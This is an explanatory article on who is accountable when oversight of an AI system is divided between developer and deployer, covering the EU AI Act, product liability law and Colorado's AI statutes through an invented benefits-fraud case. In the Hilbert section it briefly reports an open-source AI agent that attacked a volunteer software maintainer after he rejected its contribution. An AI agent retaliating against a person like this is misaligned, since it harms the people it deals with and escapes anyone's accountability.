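# Accountability for AI failures when oversight duties are split between developer and deployer

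## Developers, deployers and the two halves of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. A developer and a deployer usually share this work. The developer builds the system, or has it built, and supplies it. The deployer, which might be a benefits agency, a bank or an employer, uses it under its own authority. Lawmakers have begun to write this division into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, which calls the developer the "provider", the developer must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee it.

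When oversight is split between developer and deployer and the AI system injures someone, the injured person has to work out which part of the oversight failed, who is responsible and whether anyone will pay compensation.

### An invented case

Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud-scoring tool that a software company trained on old case files. The tool scores each claim from 0 to 100, with higher scores for claims that more closely resemble those investigators once marked as fraudulent. The agency chooses to flag every claim that scores above 70. A caseworker sees the flagged claims on a screen with two buttons, one to approve the flag and one to dismiss it, and gets through several hundred a day.

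One morning she approves a flag on a woman who cleans offices for two employers. The agency's database lists one of the woman's wages twice, so she seems to earn more than she declared, although everything she told the agency was true. Her payments stop and she falls behind on the rent.

| | Software company (developer) | Agency (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chooses what the score measures and what the caseworker sees | Writes the specification and picks this tool over others |
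| Threshold | Suggests a default | Sets the working figure |
| Data | Selects and cleans the old files for training | Supplies those files, and keeps the live records that the tool scores |
| Staffing | No say | Decides how many caseworkers there are, their training and their time per flag |
| Switching off | Can withdraw or change the software | Can stop using it at any time |

The table has no column for the caseworker, although the decision carries her name. She can dismiss an individual flag but cannot change the threshold, fix the database or turn the tool off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising oversight, lists technical expertise and the power to halt the system among the things an overseer may need, and she has neither.

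### Accountability, liability and who pays

Accountability is wider than legal liability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) provides the definition that most of this literature uses, in which a person or body has to explain its conduct to someone who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Either can exist without the other. A legislative committee might question the agency's director until she resigns, and the claimant would still have her rent arrears. Or the agency might pay the claimant a settlement without anyone explaining its conduct.

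If a court finds both the agency and the software company at fault, how much the claimant recovers can depend on how the law divides liability between them. Under joint and several liability, each owes her the whole loss, so she can collect it from whichever can pay, and that party must then recover the other's share. If the software company is bankrupt, the agency absorbs the company's share. Under several liability, each owes her only its own share, so she would bear the bankrupt company's share herself.

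An indemnity is a contract term by which one party agrees to bear another's legal losses. The company might promise to cover whatever the agency has to pay out, or the agency might promise the same to the company. The claimant never signed that contract, and it does not reduce what either organisation owes her. It does determine which organisation finally bears the loss, and so which has a financial reason to fix the tool. Contracts matter more while statutes are unfinished. EU lawmakers have postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) therefore concludes that for now contracts will determine, if anything does, whether the human fallback is real.

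### The case for dividing the duty

The argument for dividing oversight duties is that each party should answer for what it alone can control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on knowledge as well as control. Developers know the limits and usual failures of their models but not how customers will use them. The organisation that uses a system understands its own purposes but may know nothing of those limits. If either party carried the whole burden, it would be liable for things it could neither see nor change.

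Another argument for splitting responsibility is that it gives each party a reason to make the improvements only it can make. Only the software company can redesign the caseworker's screen to show why a claim scored 84, and only the agency can hire a second caseworker. If the law held the company solely responsible, the agency could save on staff at the company's risk, and if it held the agency solely responsible, the company would have little reason to redesign anything.

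Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated organisation that uses the AI as the main responsible party, while also making suppliers answerable for the risks they shape. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, helped fund the research, though the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

### The case against

When two parties share a duty, each can blame the other. The company can tell the claimant that its score was only advice, that the agency set the cutoff at 70 and that a human approved the flag. The agency can reply that it relied on the company's accuracy figures. Both accounts may be true. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly redirect blame and few keep the records needed to trace a failure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that firms tend to take responsibility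 only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

Some faults also belong to neither half alone. A wage entered twice does little damage if a person reads the whole file, and a score that reacts to undeclared income is sensible when records are accurate. Together, they cut off an honest claimant. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a risk can arise from how components interact and stay hidden until the system is in use. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the same mismatch in automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. The developer controls some of its causes, such as screen layout, while others, such as workload and motivation, arise inside the deployer.

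The evidence is also split. The company has the training files and test results, while the agency has the live records, the staffing figures and the log of how often caseworkers dismissed a flag. The claimant has only a letter, but she may need both sets of documents to prove fault. Commercial confidentiality can keep even the agency from seeing what the company knows.

Finally, one of the two may owe the claimant nothing. The software company has no contract with her, and a court may decide that it owed her no duty of care. In the United States, a state agency can often rely on sovereign immunity, which blocks claims for damages against a state that has not consented to them. If the agency is immune and the company owes only its own share, she bears the rest of the loss.

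These objections apply more to dividing liability than to dividing oversight tasks. A legislature could give developers and deployers different tasks and still make each liable to the victim for the full loss. Finger-pointing and bankruptcy would then do victims much less harm, but one party would sometimes pay for what it could not control, which Reed and colleagues object to. This arrangement would not address immunity, and the claimant would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.

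### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it a distortion to blame either whoever sits at the top or the organisation as a whole. He wanted to ask whether each individual helped to cause the outcome and acted freely.

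That test is more useful than it might seem. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) pointed out that a harm described in general terms may not be traceable to anyone, while the same harm described narrowly often is. No one person made the claimant poor, but a particular person kept the threshold at 70 after, say, half of the spring's appeals had succeeded. Thompson also narrowed the excuse of ignorance. A manager need not have foreseen a particular caseworker's mistake, because any competent official should expect common patterns of fault, and hurried approval of several hundred flags a day is surely one.

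He conceded that the test has limits, because the people who knew of a defect may not have been the people with the power to fix it. His remedy was to name overseers in advance and charge them with watching how the organisation works, so that if they fail everyone knows whom to blame. An agency can do this internally, but nobody has authority over both the agency and the software company, so a contract or a statute would have to create the post. The developer's side may also include many parties. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies the many-hands problem to machine learning, notes that a firm building on other people's models and toolkits adds a potentially indefinite number of contributors.

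### Blame for the nearest person

When responsibility for a system is divided and no one is clearly accountable, blame for a failure often falls on the person closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) took her term from the part of a car that buckles to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a system by absorbing the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it.

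One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because of misleading instrument readings, and managers had tolerated a clogging pipe for weeks, but the press blamed human error. Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is a closer parallel to divided oversight. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misread what followed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working so long as the pilot gets a set amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the handover, so if it goes wrong, the pilot is the only component left that can have failed. A caseworker who receives scores from a tool that passed all its tests is in much the same position.

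Elish also discussed the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the woman, and the company's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. A prosecutor found no criminal liability on Uber's part, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, Reuters reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The driver may well have been at fault, since police suspected that she was streaming a television programme, but a person at fault can still be in a crumple zone if she carries more than her share of the responsibility.

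Developer and deployer can both use a system's operators as a crumple zone, blaming them when it fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief also blamed them, citing sloppy investigative work, and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. He admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The paper grants that the officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

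The pattern may not be general. Elish picked famous accidents, studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and supplied a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer got the blame. The harm had come to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way to see the fault. Wrongful benefit cuts also tend to surface slowly, so by Elish's reasoning the caseworker might escape the worst of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) gives some experimental support for the broader tendency. It found that people shift responsibility away from the AI and on to the human member of a mixed team. But that result concerns how people divide responsibility between a person and a machine, not between a person and the two organisations behind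 the machine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent (software that acts by itself towards a goal) and the person who reviews the agent's work. The book considers a reviewer who approves 300 of a system's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. It treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed and holds that the organisation stays accountable.

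### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, thinks that the hands are easier to find than all this suggests. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sorts the human choices behind any machine-learning system into five layers:

- the objective, or what the system learns to aim at (here, resemblance to past findings of fraud);
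- training, including the choice of data;
- deployment, which takes in the audience, the safeguards and the threshold of 70;
- use, case by case;
- care afterwards, when someone notices the failures and corrects them, or does not.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the result reflects a deliberate choice by that party, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility follows. Unpredictable output does not excuse a party, just as the maker of a fair die chooses the odds even though they don't choose any particular throw. A company that knows its tool wrongly flags some honest people therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not intend to flag a particular person. If the parties' contributions cannot be separated, he would apply joint and several liability.

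He admits gaps, two of which matter to the claimant. Apportioning harm among several companies is hard, and he points to the American Superfund law on toxic waste, under which polluters must prove how small their share was. Proving fault inside an opaque model is also hard, so he favours presuming a defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to rebut that presumption.

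Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, but no court has adopted his scheme. Its weak point is the claim that every layer has an identifiable person behind it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on the literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals to argue that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer for a failure, however hard anyone tries. Their example is an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Its operator could not be identified. A benefits agency with a signed purchase contract is a much easier case, and Hilbert is probably right that the people responsible there can be named, although naming them does not remove an immunity. His scheme also places end users and operators, including the caseworker, at the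 layer of care afterwards, so anyone applying it would have to ask how much she could have done.

Hilbert writes about machine learning, but several of the most damaging benefits systems ran on fixed rules. His reasoning applies easily to them too, because somebody wrote those rules.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to each failure, whatever the technology: who designed the system, who ran it, who could have stopped it, who had to answer for what happened, and what the injured people received. In the invented case, the answers might be that the software company designed the system, the agency ran it, and either of them could have stopped it. The caseworker, who could not have stopped it, might be the one who had to answer for what happened, and the injured people might have received eight months of back payments but nothing for their rent arrears.

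## The EU AI Act: one party designs the oversight, the other carries it out

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of its other duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the fraud-scoring tool in the invented case would almost certainly be covered.

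The Act does not cover every benefits system. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. A formula that compares two income figures and sends a bill for the difference would probably fall outside the Act even if it harmed many people. Expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded, probably still count. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, lists them among the technologies that certification bodies may assess.

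The developer also has a say in whether its own system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), it can conclude that a tool on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because the tool only does preparatory work for a human decision, and no authority checks that conclusion before launch. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can end up making it if the person relies on it too heavily. The benefits agency's tool should not qualify for this exception, because it excludes systems that profile individuals.

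### What the developer must build and explain

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(3), the developer can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the benefits case, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the wage entries behind a score of 84, and a measure for the agency might be a daily limit on the flags each caseworker handles.

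The developer may use either kind of measure or both. That choice matters because a new screen costs the developer far more than a paragraph in the manual. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, so a paragraph will not always be enough. It is still unclear how much a developer can leave to the manual.

Under Article 14(4), the developer must also supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, so far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

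- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

The caseworker can override a single output with the dismiss button on her screen. But a bare score gives her little to interpret, and only her managers can stop the tool. The Act may well allow managers alone to hold that power, since the agency could assign it to one of them and still call it human oversight.

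The Act specifies a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This would guard against false matches like the one in Detroit, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum work if they consider the rule disproportionate.

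Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and comprehensible to the deployer. Among other things, the instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it can cause harm, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Much of the deployer's duty is to follow these instructions.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The agency must take technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to its instructions (26(1)). It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (26(2)). It can decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the measures the developer has indicated (26(3)).

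Article 26(5) also requires the agency to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the agency has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the regulator. An agency that causes harm by departing from the instructions has broken Article 26(1), but the duty to suspend does not clearly apply to it.

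Article 26(4) requires the agency to ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. This does not clearly cover a wage listed twice in its database. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so the error would still be unlawful, but under a different statute that a different regulator would probably enforce.

The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the invented case, the claimant waited eight months for her back payments. Unless another law required longer storage, an agency that kept the logs for only six months could have deleted the record of how its caseworker handled the flag before the dispute ended.

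Some deployers do not realise that they have duties of their own. A practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes a recurring misconception about Article 26 in the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*: "That is the vendor's job."

### A caseworker who approves every flag

Suppose the logs survive, and they show that the caseworker approved every flag for a year.

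The software company would need to show that it designed the tool for effective oversight, enabled overseers to stay aware of automation bias and described the oversight measures in its instructions. Its best defence is that it did all this and the agency ignored it. The company could point to the dismiss button on the screen and argue that the agency gave the overseer three hundred flags a day when the manual recommended no more than sixty. If the manual really contained that limit, the defence is good and the agency has broken Article 26(1).

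If the manual did not mention workload, the agency has a stronger case. It trained the caseworker and gave her authority to dismiss flags. It monitored the tool on the basis of the instructions, which mentioned neither time per flag nor approval rates, and Article 26(3) left staffing to the agency. It could add that nobody can judge a score without seeing the reasons behind it, and only the software company could have put those reasons on the screen.

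The Act does not treat one party's breach as an excuse for the other's, so a regulator could find against both. The agency's reliance on the manual is weaker than it looks, because Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" whatever the manual contains, and a minute and a half per case is hard to describe that way. The software company's defence has a similar weakness, because Article 14(3) requires measures that fit the context of use, and a firm that sells to benefits agencies knows how busy caseworkers are.

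So on paper, it is difficult for both parties to escape responsibility. But "effective", "necessary" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation. No court has applied them to these duties, and the technical standards that should define them are late. Each party would probably hire an expert to testify that it had met its own duties.

The Act puts no duty on the caseworker. A regulator could not fine her for approving flags, though her employer could still discipline her.

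### Why automation bias is hard to assign

A perfect approval rate does not prove that anything went wrong, because a careful person might also approve nearly everything if the tool is very accurate. To establish a failure, a regulator would have to show that automation bias influenced the approvals.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. It places the explicit duty to address this bias on the developer, although many of the causes lie with the deployer. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias.

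One proposal is to read Articles 14 and 26 together. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, then the "competence, training" and "support" that Article 26(2) requires should include help in resisting it, so far as the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not spell it out, and an agency facing a fine would surely contest it.

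Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a software company can't meet the requirement on awareness of automation bias just by putting a warning on the login screen, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and nobody can know whether a warning works without checking. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best method, but they doubt that lawmakers would require something so costly for every high-risk system.

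Proof is even harder, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely reveals a bias. Re-running the caseworker's year under controlled conditions would cost too much, so courts will probably rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps showing three seconds per approval would be useful evidence, which is another reason the retention period for logs matters.

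The right answer may also be unclear. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, the developer treats a tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails the developer's test. With so few candidates, though, the employer might reasonably think the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the developer's threshold. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who accepts the tool's list has made a mistake. Benefits cases are easier in this respect, because a tribunal can establish what the claimant earned.

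Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that, because the Act names only over-reliance, developers may design screens that push people to reject good output. A benefits agency might accept this if fewer people wrongly lose benefits, but an overseer who wrongly overrides a medical alert can hurt a patient.

### When the deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that used a general chatbot to decide which claims looked suspicious would meet the third condition.

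Moving the threshold from 80 to 70 would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the software company offers the threshold as a setting. A modification is substantial only if the developer did not plan for it in its original assessment of the system and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. That reasoning might not hold if the agency set the threshold at 5.

An agency can also be the developer from the start, because the Act's definition includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The agency then owes both the developer's and the deployer's duties, while its contractor may owe the claimant and the regulator very little. If the contractor built a faulty screening system, the agency would rely mainly on their contract for a remedy.

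When a deployer takes over as developer of an existing system, the original developer no longer holds that role but must help its successor. The 2026 regulation made this duty more specific by requiring the original developer to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It also made breaches of these obligations punishable by large fines.

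But the original developer can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That seems fair to a company whose customer ignores the warning, though it also gives every supplier of a general tool a reason to include such a ban in its terms. An agency that goes ahead anyway takes on the developer's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

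### What the agency must assess and what the claimant can learn

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how an Annex III system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must describe the process in which the system will be used, the people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the regulator.

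The invented agency could have recorded in this assessment that one person would handle several hundred flags a day. That record would have made the problem hard to miss and given the claimant's lawyer a useful document. But the assessment describes oversight "according to the instructions for use", so if those instructions lack detail, the assessment can too. In similar cases the agency may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. The regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them. Since July 2026 the agency can also meet part of the duty by cross-referring to its data protection assessment.

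*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises developers' duties so that products can circulate freely across the EU. If that is right, a country worried about rubber-stamping could demand more from its own agencies but could not require software companies to build better screens.

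Once the system is running, the agency must tell the claimant that she is subject to it. Under Article 86, she can then ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A good explanation here would show her the duplicated wage, the fact she most needs to know.

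She has no equivalent right against the software company. Article 86 also does not clearly entitle her to the caseworker's approval rate or the company's test results, which would show whether oversight had failed in general or only in her case.

### AI agents

The Act divides oversight duties on the assumption that a system produces an output and a person decides what to do with it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this assumption fits poorly with AI agents, which take many steps with little supervision.

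They begin with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and offered to deliver products in person. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the case matters for oversight because no single output was the failure, so it is hard to identify when somebody should have pressed "override".

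An agent's supply chain can include the developer of the underlying model, the developer of the agent and the deployer, and each may know things the others do not. The Act relies heavily on developers to pass information down this chain, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this inadequate when responsibility is fragmented. They discuss the Act's oversight duties chiefly as duties of the two kinds of developer. The deployer's duties are modest by comparison, even though it decides which accounts and tools the agent can use. It must assign suitable people, follow the instructions and monitor.

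The Act has some room to adapt to agents. Article 14(3) ties oversight to a system's autonomy, so an agent that can stop payments by itself should need stronger measures than a tool that scores claims. A stop button also suits an agent well. A more basic problem is that most agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. An agent that answers an agency's correspondence might fall outside Articles 14 and 26, even if a mistake in one of its letters leads a claimant to miss a deadline.

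### Delays and systems already in use

The duties in Articles 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Right to an explanation (Article 86) begins, with the doubt described below |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, such as benefits, hiring and credit tools |
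| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation left Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 unchanged but weakened a related duty in Article 4. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The stricter requirement in Article 26(2) for people who oversee high-risk systems remains. The European Commission must now write guidelines on Article 26, which might eventually settle how much "support" that article requires.

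Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right in Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation did not move that date, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. An agency that received a request today could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

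If a high-risk system goes on sale or into use before the duties start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a bank could buy a new copy of an unchanged credit-scoring tool in 2029 and the copy would still be exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An agency that bought the fraud tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years without having to provide the oversight described in Article 26. On a literal reading, claimants would also have no right to an explanation under Article 86 during that time.

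### Who enforces the duties

Under Article 99, breaches of the developer's duties or of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms the cap is the lower of the two, and the 2026 regulation extended this lower cap to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger. A software company with a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum fine of €600,000.

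Public bodies may face no fine, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its public authorities. The argument for exempting them is that a fine only moves public money from one budget to another, possibly at the expense of services. But in the benefits case, an exemption could leave only the software company at risk of a fine, even though the agency chose the staffing and the threshold. Penalties for a missing impact assessment also depend on national law, because Article 27 is not on the list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum.

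Beyond fines, the Act lets national regulators, which it calls market surveillance authorities, inspect developers' documentation, data sets and source code and demand corrections. Anyone can complain to these regulators, and they are well placed to bring together evidence that is divided between developer and deployer. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, but since the 2026 changes their requests under the Act have to go through the market surveillance authority.

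*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities share enforcement with the European Commission, which can divide a single case. The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is the developer or belongs to the same corporate group. If the software company had built the fraud tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would investigate the company and a national authority would investigate the agency. The two have to cooperate, but each would start with only part of the evidence.

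### Compensation comes from other laws

The AI Act gives the claimant no right to damages, and any fine goes to public funds. To deal with compensation, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault and certain other facts, courts would also have presumed that the fault had influenced the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

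The directive might not have helped this claimant even if lawmakers had passed it. Its recitals excluded harm that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only supplied advice, on the reasoning that ordinary law can trace such harm to a human act. The agency would have argued that its caseworker made the assessment, and the claimant would have replied that a caseworker who approves every flag is not assessing anything.

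The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is what remains at EU level, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

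The directive deals with several of the difficulties that come from splitting oversight:

- **Evidence.** If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Proof.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act might qualify. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough for the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.
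- **Joint liability.** Businesses that are liable under the directive for the same damage, such as a developer and the maker of a faulty component, are jointly and severally liable. A developer also cannot reduce what it owes because somebody else's conduct contributed.

If a defective hospital tool wrongly ranks a stroke patient as low priority, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the delay causes brain damage, the patient could recover the full loss from the developer, who could not subtract the nurse's share. The directive therefore largely removes the developer's advantage in blaming the nurse in that patient's claim.

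The directive helps the benefits claimant much less. It compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Her loss is money she should have received. The recitals classify this as pure economic loss, which, like discrimination or a breach of privacy, does not by itself create liability. The duplicated wage is arguably corrupted data, but it is in the agency's professional records.

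If the episode had made her ill, for example with diagnosed depression, she might be able to claim the cost of treatment and the wages lost to the illness, provided she could show that a defect in the tool caused it. She still could not recover the stopped payments this way. The directive places liability on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so the agency would be liable only if it counted as the manufacturer, for example because it had the tool built.

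To get the benefit itself, she has to appeal against the agency's decision. For compensation for the rent arrears, she has to rely on national law on the liability of public bodies or on EU data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage from a breach, and the inaccurate wage record may be a breach. She could normally bring that claim only against the agency because, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the deployer controls the processing of personal data when it uses an AI system, and a company that merely supplies the system does not usually become a joint controller.

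## Colorado's two AI laws: from duties of care to shares of fault

Colorado has passed two laws on the use of AI in important decisions about people, and the second replaced the first before the state had enforced any of it. The first, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, placed the same general duty of care on developers and deployers. The second, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), lists the documents and notices each must provide. It also sets rules for how courts divide fault between developer and deployer, but only in discrimination cases. The EU AI Act has no such rules.

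### A duty of care that nobody enforced

SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so each company would have been judged against what a sensible company in its position would do. The attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

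Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations in May 2024. A month later he, the attorney general and the law's own sponsors called for changes to it, as Simon recounts in *Colorado's AI Act*. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session to revise it, but the talks broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability.

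Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, wanted to make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* describes the terms. His first version excused a developer that had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and could not have foreseen it, but an amendment removed that exception. A developer would have been liable alongside the deployer if the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate, or did not materially alter the output with its own data and judgement. Whichever party paid could have recovered the other's share, in percentages set by the court.

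Rodriguez argued that a deployer accused of discrimination may not know everything about the system it bought. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation replied that developers and deployers both wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled. Rodriguez asked Adams Price, board chair of the Colorado Technology Association, about a developer whose unmodified product causes harm when customers use it as intended. "Someone should have liability," Price answered. "I don't think both should have liability."

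The chief data officer of the governor's technology office also warned that the provision could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if its vendors misused AI. Rodriguez withdrew the amendment, but the deal collapsed anyway, and legislators only delayed the start date to 30 June 2026.

In spring 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Colorado AI Act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) calls this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and xAI then agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that he approved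 it because legislators were likely to replace the law, not because he thought the challenge would succeed.

Legislators replaced the old law within three weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the court's order stops Weiser from enforcing the old one until then.

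### What each party must now do

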